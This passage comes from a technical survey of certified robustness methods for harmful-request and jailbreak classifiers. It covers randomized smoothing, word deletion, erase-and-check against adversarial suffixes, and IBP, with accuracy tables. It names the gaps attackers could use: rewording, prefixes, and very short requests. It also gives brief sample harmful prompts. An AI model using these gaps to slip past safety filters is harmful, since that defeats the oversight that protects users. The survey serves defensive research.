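where p is the winning label's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations: 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. If σ is 0.5, a 90% vote certifies a radius of 0.64 and a 99% vote certifies 1.16. With more than two labels, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(winner's share) − Φ⁻¹(runner-up's share)).

The proof works because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. For a given vote share, the base classifier that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its winning share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and stays above one half until the distance reaches the certified radius. Every other base classifier that starts with the same share keeps at least as much of the vote. Cohen and colleagues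 also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote shares alone.

This is a Lipschitz bound in another form. If we treat Φ⁻¹(p) as the classifier's score, that score can change by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input, however erratic the base classifier is. Dividing the score by 1/σ gives the formula above. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant but leaves the classifier less detail to work with. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, clean accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. More noise also allowed certification at larger radii. The classifier with σ = 0.25 had a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, and the one with σ = 1 had 12% at a radius of 3.

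Linear classifiers avoid this loss because smoothing doesn't change any of their labels. Smoothing would therefore neither help nor hurt a logistic regression like the one that matched Thapliyal's jailbreak detector.

An ordinary classifier has had little training on heavily altered inputs and may mislabel them, which makes the vote wrong or too close to certify much. Developers therefore retrain the base classifier on altered inputs, which makes smoothing a kind of certified training.

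Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the operator estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if 1,000 copies out of 1,000 agree, the operator can claim only that p is at least 99.7% (at 95% confidence), which caps the radius at about 2.75σ. Using 4,000 copies takes four times the computing and raises the cap by roughly 15%, to about 3.2σ. The operator also needs a vote to label each request, including those that nobody wants to certify.

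### Deleting words

Bell-curve noise has no direct equivalent for words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that language models work with a fixed vocabulary, and a word plus a small random number isn't another word. Some text methods instead hide random words behind a mask symbol. *CertMoE* (2026) does this for language models built from many specialized subnetworks. Masking certifies only against replaced words, so the guarantee no longer holds if even one word is inserted.

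*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words instead, which lets it certify against insertions, deletions and replacements together. For each copy, it deletes each word independently with the same probability, often 90%, and the base classifier labels what remains.

Suppose an attacker replaces r words. In some copies, all r replacements happen to be among the deleted words, and those copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. With a deletion rate of d, their share is dʳ. In the worst case, every other copy changes its vote, so the winner loses up to 1 − dʳ and the runner-up gains as much. The label is safe as long as

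winner's share − runner-up's share > 2 × (1 − dʳ)

If the deletion rate is 90% and the vote is 95% to 5%, the lead is 0.90. Five edits can reduce that lead by at most 0.82, but six can reduce it by up to 0.94, enough to erase it, so the certified radius is five edits. Insertions and deletions never help the attacker more than replacements do. Even a unanimous vote certifies at most six edits at a 90% deletion rate, three at 80%, and thirteen at 95%.

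Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a standard transformer, on texts with words deleted. Their tasks included detecting spam and unreliable news, where people also try to evade filters, but not detecting harmful requests. The table gives clean accuracy at four deletion rates.

| Task (average length) | Ordinary | 80% deleted | 90% | 95% | 99% | Median radius at 90% (word edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
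| News topics (38 words) | 94.84% | 93.33% | 91.72% | 87.75% | 25.05% | 3 |
| Film reviews (231) | 93.47% | 89.60% | 88.26% | 85.58% | 68.02% | 2 |
| Spam (228) | 98.02% | 97.81% | 97.81% | 97.81% | 84.19% | 6 |
| Unreliable news (270) | 99.16% | 98.85% | 98.28% | 96.11% | 86.89% | 6 |
| Satirical news (385) | 94.22% | 95.60% | 93.18% | 92.07% | 85.81% | 5 |

These classifiers are far more accurate than the Lipschitz-bounded convolutional networks of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which scored about 75% on the same news topics and film reviews. However, they need more computation. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 copies to choose each label and 4,000 to certify it. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being invalid.

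The spam emails and film reviews are almost equally long, yet deleting 90% of the words lowered accuracy by 0.2 points for the spam filter and 5.2 points for the review classifier. In the spam test, that is about five more mistakes among 2,378 emails. Huang and colleagues suggest that whether a review is positive can depend on a single word such as "not", while evidence of fake news is usually spread through the text. At a 90% deletion rate, any given word is missing from nine in ten of the copies the classifier votes on, so a decisive word has little effect on the result. Safety classifiers handle both kinds of text. A long scam message probably resembles spam, while a request that one word makes harmful is closer to the film reviews.

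The benefits also differed between the tasks. Under an attack that replaces words with synonyms, the ordinary review classifier labeled 8% of reviews correctly and the smoothed one 54%. For spam, the figures were 36% and 95%.

### Short requests

In three of the five tasks, classifiers lost more accuracy on shorter texts than on longer ones. Huang and colleagues split each test set into groups by length. At 90% deletion, the film-review classifier lost 5.8 points on the shortest group (92 words on average) and 2.2 on the longest (461 words). For unreliable news, the losses were 2.1 and 0.2 points, and news topics followed the same pattern. For spam and satirical news, the classifiers lost more on the longest texts (1.0 and 2.0 points) than on the shortest (0.3 and 0).

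Many chatbot requests are much shorter than any of these, and for very short ones we can calculate the result. At a 90% deletion rate, a six-word request loses all its words in 0.9⁶ = 53% of copies. The base classifier gives a blank text the same label every time, so the blank copies decide the vote. "Write a letter threatening my neighbour" and "Plan a birthday dinner for ten" both have six words, so an exact vote must give them the same label, however good the base classifier is. If blank text counts as harmless, the classifier misses every harmful request of six words or fewer. At a 95% deletion rate, it misses every harmful request of up to thirteen words.

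This also explains why accuracy on news topics is 25% when 99% of words are deleted. At that rate, most copies of any text under 69 words are blank, so nearly every article gets the same label out of the four possible topics.

A lower deletion rate for short texts would reduce the problem but also make the certificates smaller. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the proof to deletion rates that vary with properties of the input, such as its length, and reports a better balance of accuracy and robustness than a fixed rate.

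*CERT-ED* reports accuracy without separating misses from false alarms. The vote favours neither label, so the lost accuracy could come from either kind of error, and smoothing can also hurt some classes more than others.

### Swapping in synonyms

Deleting most of a text leaves unnatural fragments, so newer methods try to keep the copies readable. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model pick out the most important words and discard the rest. It then makes 1,000 copies with random words replaced by synonyms, groups the copies by meaning, and takes the vote only within the largest group. Clean accuracy was 84.3% on news topics and 91.0% on short film-review sentences, compared with 82.3% and 84.2% for masking. The paper gives no figure for the same model without smoothing, so we can't tell how much the method lowers accuracy.

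Wang and colleagues report average certified radii of 3.5 words on the news topics and 1.6 on the review sentences. These radii count edits to the shortened text. Changing one word of the original could change which words the language model keeps, so the radii aren't proofs about the text a user submits. The bound also requires a worst-case figure for how often an attack changes the base classifier's answer, but the method uses an estimate based on the unattacked text instead.

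The proof also requires a masked word to leave no trace, so that an attacker's replacement disappears with it. But a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so if an attacker changes "polite" to "rude", the copies will contain synonyms of "rude". The grouping step is similarly flawed, since an attack can change which copies are in the largest group. Because of these gaps, *CluCERT*'s radii are estimates, though it did reduce the success of two known attacks and may still be a useful defence.

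### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues' method, erase-and-check, starts with an ordinary safety classifier, which they call the filter. To defend against text added at the end of a prompt, it runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a chosen limit. Erase-and-check flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions, rather than taking a vote.

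Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt, and an attacker adds seven tokens to the end. After seven erasures, the filter checks the original prompt and flags it, whatever the seven tokens were. Recall on attacked prompts is therefore at least as high as recall on plain ones for any addition within the limit, so an operator can measure the guaranteed recall without running any attacks.

When the filter was Llama 2, an open chat model told to answer "harmful" or "not harmful", this guaranteed recall was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With a limit of 20 tokens, the system correctly labelled 94% of harmless prompts.

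All of the lost accuracy is in that second figure. Erase-and-check always checks the full prompt too, so it flags everything the filter alone would flag, and recall on unaltered prompts can't fall. But harmless prompts now have to pass up to 21 checks instead of one. Without its last two words, "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" reads like a request for help with an assault. People who put their innocent explanation at the end of a request are the most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

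With the same filter, the false-alarm rate on real traffic would probably be higher than 6%. ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, on subjects such as Marie Curie and Halloween traditions. They averaged about 15 tokens, so most had fewer than 20 tokens to erase. A stronger filter than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, would presumably do better.

#### How false alarms add up

If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, and the 21 checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

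1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 2.1%

In practice the checks are correlated, because two versions that differ by one token usually get the same label. If all 21 checks always agreed, the rate would stay at 0.1%. The real rate should lie between 0.1% and the rate for independent checks, unless the filter makes more mistakes on fragments than on whole prompts.

In a million mostly harmless requests, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 2.1% would increase the number of harmless requests sent to reviewers from about 1,000 to about 21,000.

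Covering more kinds of addition requires many more checks. The table assumes a harmless prompt of 100 tokens and the same 0.1% rate per check.

| Additions covered | Versions to check | False-alarm rate if checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 2.1% |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 | 84% |
| Up to 3 tokens scattered anywhere | 166,751 | practically 100% |

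Correlation between the checks evidently helps a lot to preserve accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues tested three scattered tokens on 30 short harmless prompts, accuracy fell only slightly, even though a 15-token prompt requires 576 checks. Accuracy fell faster for inserted blocks than for suffixes.

An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the filter's threshold, but recall then falls on both plain and attacked prompts. Another option is to retrain the filter, as Kumar and colleagues did when they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on harmless prompts and versions with tokens erased, all labelled harmless. It flagged all 120 harmful test prompts and labelled 98% of the harmless ones correctly at the 20-token limit. With only 120 harmful prompts tested, the true recall could still be as low as 97.5%.

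This retraining could also replace false alarms with missed harmful prompts. It would train the filter to treat "How do I best choke an opponent" as harmless because those words begin a harmless question, and the filter might then pass them when someone asks with harmful intent. The test prompts were too easy to show whether this happens.

#### Why not take a vote?

Kumar and colleagues also tried a majority vote over the same erased versions, which keeps one misclassified fragment from getting a harmless prompt flagged. With a limit of 20 tokens, a vote can certify at most 10 added tokens, since a longer addition could leave some of the attacker's text in most of the versions. The certifiable length is often shorter, because a harmful prompt cut short may no longer look harmful, and its fragments then count as votes for harmless. On 50 harmful prompts, the highest recall the vote could have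 guaranteed was well below that of erase-and-check.

A variant that uses less compute checks only a random fifth of the erased versions. It caught over 90% of prompts carrying suffixes from one known attack, but it has no certificate, because the sample may leave out the version with the whole suffix erased.

### What falls outside the certificates

Rewording is still the largest gap in what these certificates cover, because paraphrasing a whole sentence usually changes far more words than any of them cover. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may make many edits.

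Erase-and-check's guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker changes one word of the harmful request itself, erasing can't restore the original, and Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work. The suffix version also gives no guarantee against text added at the beginning of a prompt, or against more than 20 tokens added at the end.

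## Measuring the average loss and asking whether it is avoidable

On a standard set of small photographs, well-tuned certified training lowers a network's accuracy by 9 to 35 percentage points compared with ordinary training, depending on the radius. The few studies of certificates for safety classifiers don't report a comparable figure. Part of the loss on images comes from methods that constrain the network more than its certificates require, and better tuning has already recovered some of it. An additional problem with text is that a harmful request and a harmless one can differ by only a word or two, and a classifier that labels both correctly can't be certified on either against changes of that size.

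### Setting up a fair comparison

The loss is the difference in accuracy between a certified classifier and an uncertified control, so it depends on the choice of control. A matched control has the same base model and training data but is trained only for accuracy. If an operator instead compares a certified convolutional network with the transformer already in production, the difference also includes the effect of changing the architecture. That combined figure matters for the decision to deploy, but the operator needs a matched control to measure how much of it certified training causes.

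The two classifiers also need the same false-alarm rate. Suppose the control catches 90% of harmful requests with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the certified classifier catches 89% with a rate of 3%. At these thresholds, the loss is one point of recall. If the operator raises the certified classifier's threshold until its false-alarm rate is also 1%, its recall might fall to 75%, a loss of 15 points. Lowering the threshold also widens the margin of every flagged text, so more harmful texts get certificates even though the classifier is no better. An operator should therefore set both thresholds before counting certificates.

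Certified training always has some setting that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, such as κ in IBP or the deletion rate in smoothing, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead badly. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead searches for each method's whole trade-off curve, meaning the settings at which neither kind of accuracy can rise without the other falling. One method it tests is SABR, which applies IBP only to a small region around the worst alteration an attack can find. An earlier benchmark, *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), had tuned SABR mainly for certified accuracy and reported 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Kaulen and colleagues got 42.1% and 27.4% from the same method and architecture. An ordinary network of that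 architecture has a clean accuracy of 48.0%, so better tuning removed about two thirds of the apparent loss in clean accuracy.

Developers should choose settings on validation data, which they use for neither training nor testing. Researchers in this field commonly tune on the test images, and Kaulen and colleagues did so for their main figures to keep them comparable, though they call the practice "clearly problematic". When they tuned on a validation set, every curve got worse at the smaller of two radii and nearly every curve got worse at the larger one. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance. Some of the drop may have occurred because they set aside a fifth of the training images for validation, and a network trained on fewer images usually does worse.

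Retraining the same configuration with different random seeds also changed the results, with standard deviations of up to half a point, so Kaulen and colleagues disregard differences smaller than that.

### What certified training costs on images

*CTBENCH* includes a seven-layer convolutional network with ordinary training as a matched control. The table below compares it with three alternatives that have the same architecture. MTL-IBP mixes the loss under attack with the IBP loss. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The radius is the most that each brightness value can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives clean accuracy, with certified accuracy in brackets.

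| Images and radius | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MTL-IBP, *CTBENCH* | SABR, Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 98.7% (93.9%) | 98.8% (93.4%) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 78.8% (64.4%) | 82.0% (64.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 78.7% | 54.3% (35.4%) | 56.1% (34.3%) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 36.0% (27.7%) | 42.1% (27.4%) |

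With the better-tuned SABR, the loss in clean accuracy is 0.7 points on digits, 5.9 on TinyImageNet, and 9.3 or 35.2 on CIFAR-10, depending on the radius. The loss varies too much with the task and the radius for a single number to be applied to a safety classifier. The certified networks' results are also somewhat better than they should be, because both groups tuned on the test images.

The adversarial-training column helps separate the accuracy lost by resisting attacks from the accuracy lost by making that resistance provable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Under a strong attack, the network labelled 72.4% of images correctly, compared with 67.7% for MTL-IBP. Most of MTL-IBP's loss at that radius therefore comes from making the network certifiable. At 8/255, both networks labelled about 36% of images correctly under attack, but MTL-IBP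 lost 37 points of clean accuracy and adversarial training lost 12.6. The verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained networks, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Their resistance could also be weaker against a better attack. Still, an operator who would accept resistance to known attacks could keep much more clean accuracy.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stalled at the larger radius, 8/255. A plain IBP network from 2021 reached 35.0%, and Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.4% by tuning the same method, the oldest in the comparison. No newer method clearly beats that result. Newer methods do help at smaller radii, and Kaulen and colleagues found that these methods kept more clean accuracy than earlier studies had suggested.

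#### Lipschitz networks at a larger scale

Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant have improved faster. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built such networks with up to two billion parameters. Their weight matrices rotate vectors without stretching them, which keeps every layer's constant at 1. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the networks instead shift some of the numbers at each position to neighbouring positions, which also avoids stretching.

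Its radius limits the total change to the image, measured as a straight-line distance, so it isn't comparable with the radii above. A radius of 36/255, or 0.14, allows one brightness value to change by 14% of its range, or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to change by about 0.25% each. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. Some of the networks also trained on artificial images from a generative model.

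| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
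| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt, in the last row, has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network in *CTBENCH*, which scored 91.3%. But the ordinary network has seven layers and used no generated images, whereas LipNeXt has 32 layers and a great deal of extra data, so the comparison doesn't show that certification no longer reduces accuracy. Hu and colleagues report no uncertified network of the same size trained on the same data, so their results show progress among certified networks but not how much accuracy is still lost to certification.

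In their ImageNet results, the loss grows with the radius. When trained for a radius of 36/255, the largest network had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%. When trained for a radius of 1, the same architecture had 41.0% and 22.4%. LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, reached only 18.8% and 14.2% at that radius. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier from 2019 still did better on these images, with a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, though its certificates are only probabilistic.

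### When a loss is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it trains on. Each input contains one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than chance. For example, there might be 10,000 weak clues, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them cancels most of the random variation, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average points to the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 can move the average to around −0.03, so that it points to the wrong label 99.9% of the time.

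A classifier with 99% clean accuracy mislabels only 1% of inputs. The strong clue is wrong for 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak clues in at least four fifths of those cases. The attacker can create the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong clue is right, and the classifier will again follow the weak clues at least four times in five. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by nearly five points here.

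The argument assumes that the attacker can shift all the weak clues at once. Thapliyal's perturbation set allows this because every number in every word's embedding can change slightly. Word edits mostly don't allow it. Two edits to a 200-word scam message leave 99% of its words, and the clues in them, unchanged. This may be why Huang and colleagues' smoothed spam filter lost so little accuracy. But two edits to a six-word request can replace a third of its words, so weak clues are much easier to overturn.

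Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, give an even simpler case. Inputs lie along a line, and the right label alternates between strips that are as wide as the largest allowed alteration. A classifier that knows the strips is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push any input across a border, so its accuracy under attack is zero. A classifier that gives every input the same label scores 50% on both. In general, they show that

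error under attack = error on unaltered inputs + share of correctly labelled inputs within reach of the decision boundary

Training can reduce the last term by moving the boundary away from the inputs. But if inputs with opposite labels are close together, any boundary that separates them must pass close to them.

This assumption is realistic for harmful text. Like the question about the wasp nest, most short harmless requests probably have a harmful neighbour within two edits. "Plan a birthday dinner for ten" is one edit from "Plan a birthday bombing for ten", so a classifier with a certificate for the dinner request must also pass the bombing request.

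Clean accuracy may barely reflect the problem. Ordinary users rarely ask for help with a birthday bombing, so a test set drawn from real traffic is unlikely to contain that request. If it doesn't, mislabelling the request won't lower measured clean accuracy, while certifying the dinner request will raise certified accuracy. An attacker can still send the bombing request. The unavoidable loss in *clean* accuracy comes from pairs of similar requests that both appear in ordinary traffic, such as "How do I kill a stuck Python process?" and a real threat in similar words. How common such pairs are depends on the product.

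### When the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reach the opposite conclusion for images. They prove that if inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and keeps every label under any alteration smaller than r. With two labels, its score can be

score = (distance to the nearest harmless input − distance to the nearest harmful input) / 2r

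and it flags an input when the score is above zero. For a harmful input, the distance to the nearest harmful input is zero and the distance to the nearest harmless one is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. An alteration smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, and the score by less than 1, so the score stays above zero. The same reasoning works for harmless inputs with the signs reversed.

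They also measured the distances in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the radius of 0.031 that researchers usually allow an attacker. The ratio was about 7 for MNIST, 3 for a set of house-number images and 36 for a selection of ImageNet classes, after they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. The data in these collections therefore do not make a loss of accuracy unavoidable at the usual radii.

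The two theories are compatible. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the clues for the two labels overlap, and the attacker can shift them by at least the distance between their averages. Yang and colleagues point out that typical attacks on images are much smaller than the gaps they measured between classes. However, their proof doesn't show how to find the classifier. Computing its score for an input requires knowing the distance from that input to every possible harmful and harmless input, including those missing from the training set.

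In practice, training falls well short of that classifier. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its training images correctly, but only 83.5% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images but only 43.5% on test images. It was accurate and robust on the images it trained on, but this did not generalize. Yang and colleagues reduced the gap with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the house numbers, dropout raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout scored 96.7%, so a smaller loss remained.

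None of these studies measured the distances between harmful and harmless texts. If distance is counted in word edits, the separation clearly fails for many short requests. In embedding space, it depends on the base model, which could place two requests close together because they share a topic. Some harmful and harmless requests are worded identically, so no measure can separate them. For example, "What could I add to her drink that she wouldn't taste?" might come from someone planning to drug a stranger or from a carer with a bitter medicine. An ordinary classifier can't label both correctly either, so certified training doesn't cause that error.

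Before starting certified training, an operator can check how well the harmful and harmless texts are separated by measuring the distance from each harmful training text to the nearest harmless one, using the certificate's distance measure. If that distance is less than twice the intended radius, the certificates for the two texts may conflict, and if it is no more than the radius itself, they must. If a large share of the pairs are this close, a smaller radius or a different perturbation set may be better. Finding no close pairs doesn't rule out a conflict, because texts outside the training set may be closer.

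### Too much constraint or too little data

With IBP, much of the loss comes from the method. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures how closely IBP's ranges match the narrowest correct ones. It defines "tightness" as the width of the narrowest correct range divided by the width of IBP's range, so a value of 1 means that IBP's ranges are exact and a value near 0 means that they are far too wide.

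A change in one input reaches the output along many paths through the network, and IBP does not account for cancellation between paths that push the output up and paths that push it down. In a network of linear layers, its ranges are exact only when all the paths between any given input and output push the same way. Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that this is a severe restriction. In a two-layer linear network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the developer can freely choose the direction of the effect for only 199 of the 10,000 input-output pairs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, IBP training pushes a network towards this form.

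The comparison of training methods used CIFAR-10, a perturbation radius of 2/255 and a small convolutional network. COLT does not use interval bound propagation (IBP), and IBP-R uses it only as a mild penalty. The accuracy figures for these two methods come from earlier publications.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
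| COLT | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Plain IBP has the tightest ranges, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower than IBP-R's and its certified accuracy is nearly 11 points lower. At this radius, the extra constraint improves neither, and a developer can avoid most of the loss by changing the method. At 8/255, the constraint has some benefit. IBP certified 31.0% of images, compared with 27.9% for IBP-R, but its clean accuracy was nine points lower.

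This explanation depends on how IBP works and makes no assumption about images, so it should also apply to text. It is consistent with the results on film reviews and question topics, where IBP lost 8 to 20 points and some growth-bound methods lost almost nothing. Opposing paths also seem useful for reading words in context. One path might raise the harm score when "kill" appears, while another lowers it when "process" is nearby. Training that discourages opposing paths would make that correction harder to learn, and could turn harmless technical questions into false alarms. Nobody tested this in the studies above, and it wouldn't apply to smoothing, which doesn't use intervals.

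Limited data is another possible cause. Hu and colleagues offer unusually direct evidence because they trained the same 256-million-parameter network with and without generated images. The extra images raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 11.6 points. Without the extra images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at that radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting.

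Developers can also use unlabelled inputs as training data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a method called *robust self-training*, in which the developer trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label extra inputs, and then trains a robust classifier on the original and newly labelled inputs together. This is attractive for safety classifiers because their operators often have little labelled harmful text but plenty of unlabelled traffic. However, the robust classifier also learns the ordinary classifier's mistakes, such as missing a kind of harm.

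More data won't necessarily close the accuracy gap, because the control benefits from it too. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on few images, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, because the altered images acted as extra examples. As they added data, the ordinary network overtook the adversarially trained one.

Accuracy on the training texts helps tell the two causes apart. If a certified classifier does badly even on those, it is probably too constrained, and more data will help little. Mao, Müller and colleagues saw this with IBP. Certified accuracy on the *training* images peaked at seven layers and fell as they deepened the network further, though widening it kept helping. If the classifier does well on the training texts but badly on new ones, as Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks did with images, the developer should look for more data or try dropout.

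Some of the measured loss may also be harmless. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that accurate models often rely on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in the training data but break when conditions change. It also argues that discouraging shortcuts lowers accuracy on familiar data. If every harmful prompt in a benchmark begins with "Write a tutorial on", an ordinary classifier can score well by detecting the phrase. A certified classifier that can't rely on the phrase would lose accuracy on the benchmark but perhaps not in use. However, the paper is about changes in conditions, and a classifier certified against small edits may still rely on shortcuts. Testing both classifiers on prompts from a different source would show whether the accuracy gap between them shrinks.

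### What we know about safety classifiers

Kezins and colleagues describe their work as the first formal safety analysis of guardrail classifiers, although Kumar and colleagues had produced certificates for one in 2023. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers in the ordinary way, based on BERT (an older, small transformer), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified them afterwards, so their study does not measure the accuracy lost through certified training. Their proofs cover only the last step, in which the classifier turns its internal representation of a text into a score.

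All three classifiers failed the test with boxes around harmful examples. Some of the harmful texts inside the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds. At least some of the unflagged points therefore represent real texts, and any box that contains one of them must fail. An ordinary recall test would have found the same misses, so the failure is less informative than it seems.

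The other test is probabilistic. Kezins and colleagues fitted bell curves to the internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts and calculated what share of this modelled distribution scores above the threshold, which they call "coverage". The balanced threshold in the table maximises recall minus the false-alarm rate. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any harmful text in the test set. Recall and false-alarm rates are based on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, and the false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

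| Classifier and threshold | Coverage | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, balanced (0.48) | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, balanced (0.37) | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 80% | 100% | 3% |

BERT reaches full coverage only at a threshold that flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts instead of 6. The texts come from ToxiGen, a collection designed to be difficult for hate-speech detectors, so the rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. Even so, an operator could hardly use that threshold.

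GPT-2's results show why classifiers need to be compared at equal false-alarm rates. It has the highest coverage of the three at the balanced threshold, but it is the worst at distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones. Its coverage is high partly because it flags a quarter of all harmless texts.

BERT's two coverage figures imply that its modelled harmful scores centre on about 0.5, almost exactly at the balanced threshold, so a small change in the threshold moves many texts across it. But the model of the scores looks unreliable. At the balanced threshold, BERT's measured recall was 86%, far above its coverage of 55%. At the pessimistic threshold of 0.13, its coverage was 100%, even though some known harmful texts scored 0.070 or less. Coverage is best read as an indirect estimate of recall, and counting how many of the 10,000 texts each classifier flags would be more informative.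 Unlike a certificate for an individual text, coverage doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve by altering that text.

The other two studies leave the average loss just as uncertain. Thapliyal's certified models appear to have labelled comments little better than chance, and Kumar and colleagues' harmless test prompts were too easy to indicate a realistic false-alarm rate. None of the three studies compares a certified safety classifier with a matched control at the same false-alarm rate, and none shows how the loss differs between harm categories, languages, or blunt and subtle requests. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) cites a related study of text classifiers in general, which examined whether certified training against word substitutions makes error rates more equal between groups.

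The most useful figures for a rough estimate come from Huang and colleagues, whose smoothed transformers lost between 0.2 and 5.2 points of clean accuracy at a 90% deletion rate. The loss would be far larger for requests of only a few words.

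## Testing rare harm categories

An average accuracy loss of a few points, like the one Huang and colleagues measured, could come almost entirely from one harm category. None of the studies of certified safety classifiers checks for this. In image classification, the classes on which ordinary networks are already least accurate tend to lose the most. Whether rare classes also lose more is less clear, because the main image datasets contain equal numbers of every class. An operator therefore has to test each harm category directly, which takes more examples than many test sets contain.

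### Noise and the weakest class

In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers at several noise levels and recorded accuracy on the worst and best of the ten classes.

| Noise (σ) | Worst class | Best class | Average certified radius of correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
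| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |

Between the first row and the last, accuracy fell by 21 points on the best class and 47 points on the worst. An unsmoothed network scored 96% on its best class and 78% on its worst. The published radii imply that average accuracy fell from about 82% to 47%. That is a large drop, but the average doesn't show that the classifier now mislabels four out of five cats.

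Smoothing gives much worse results when the network has not trained on noisy images. When Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a network at σ = 0.5, its accuracy was zero on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on one.

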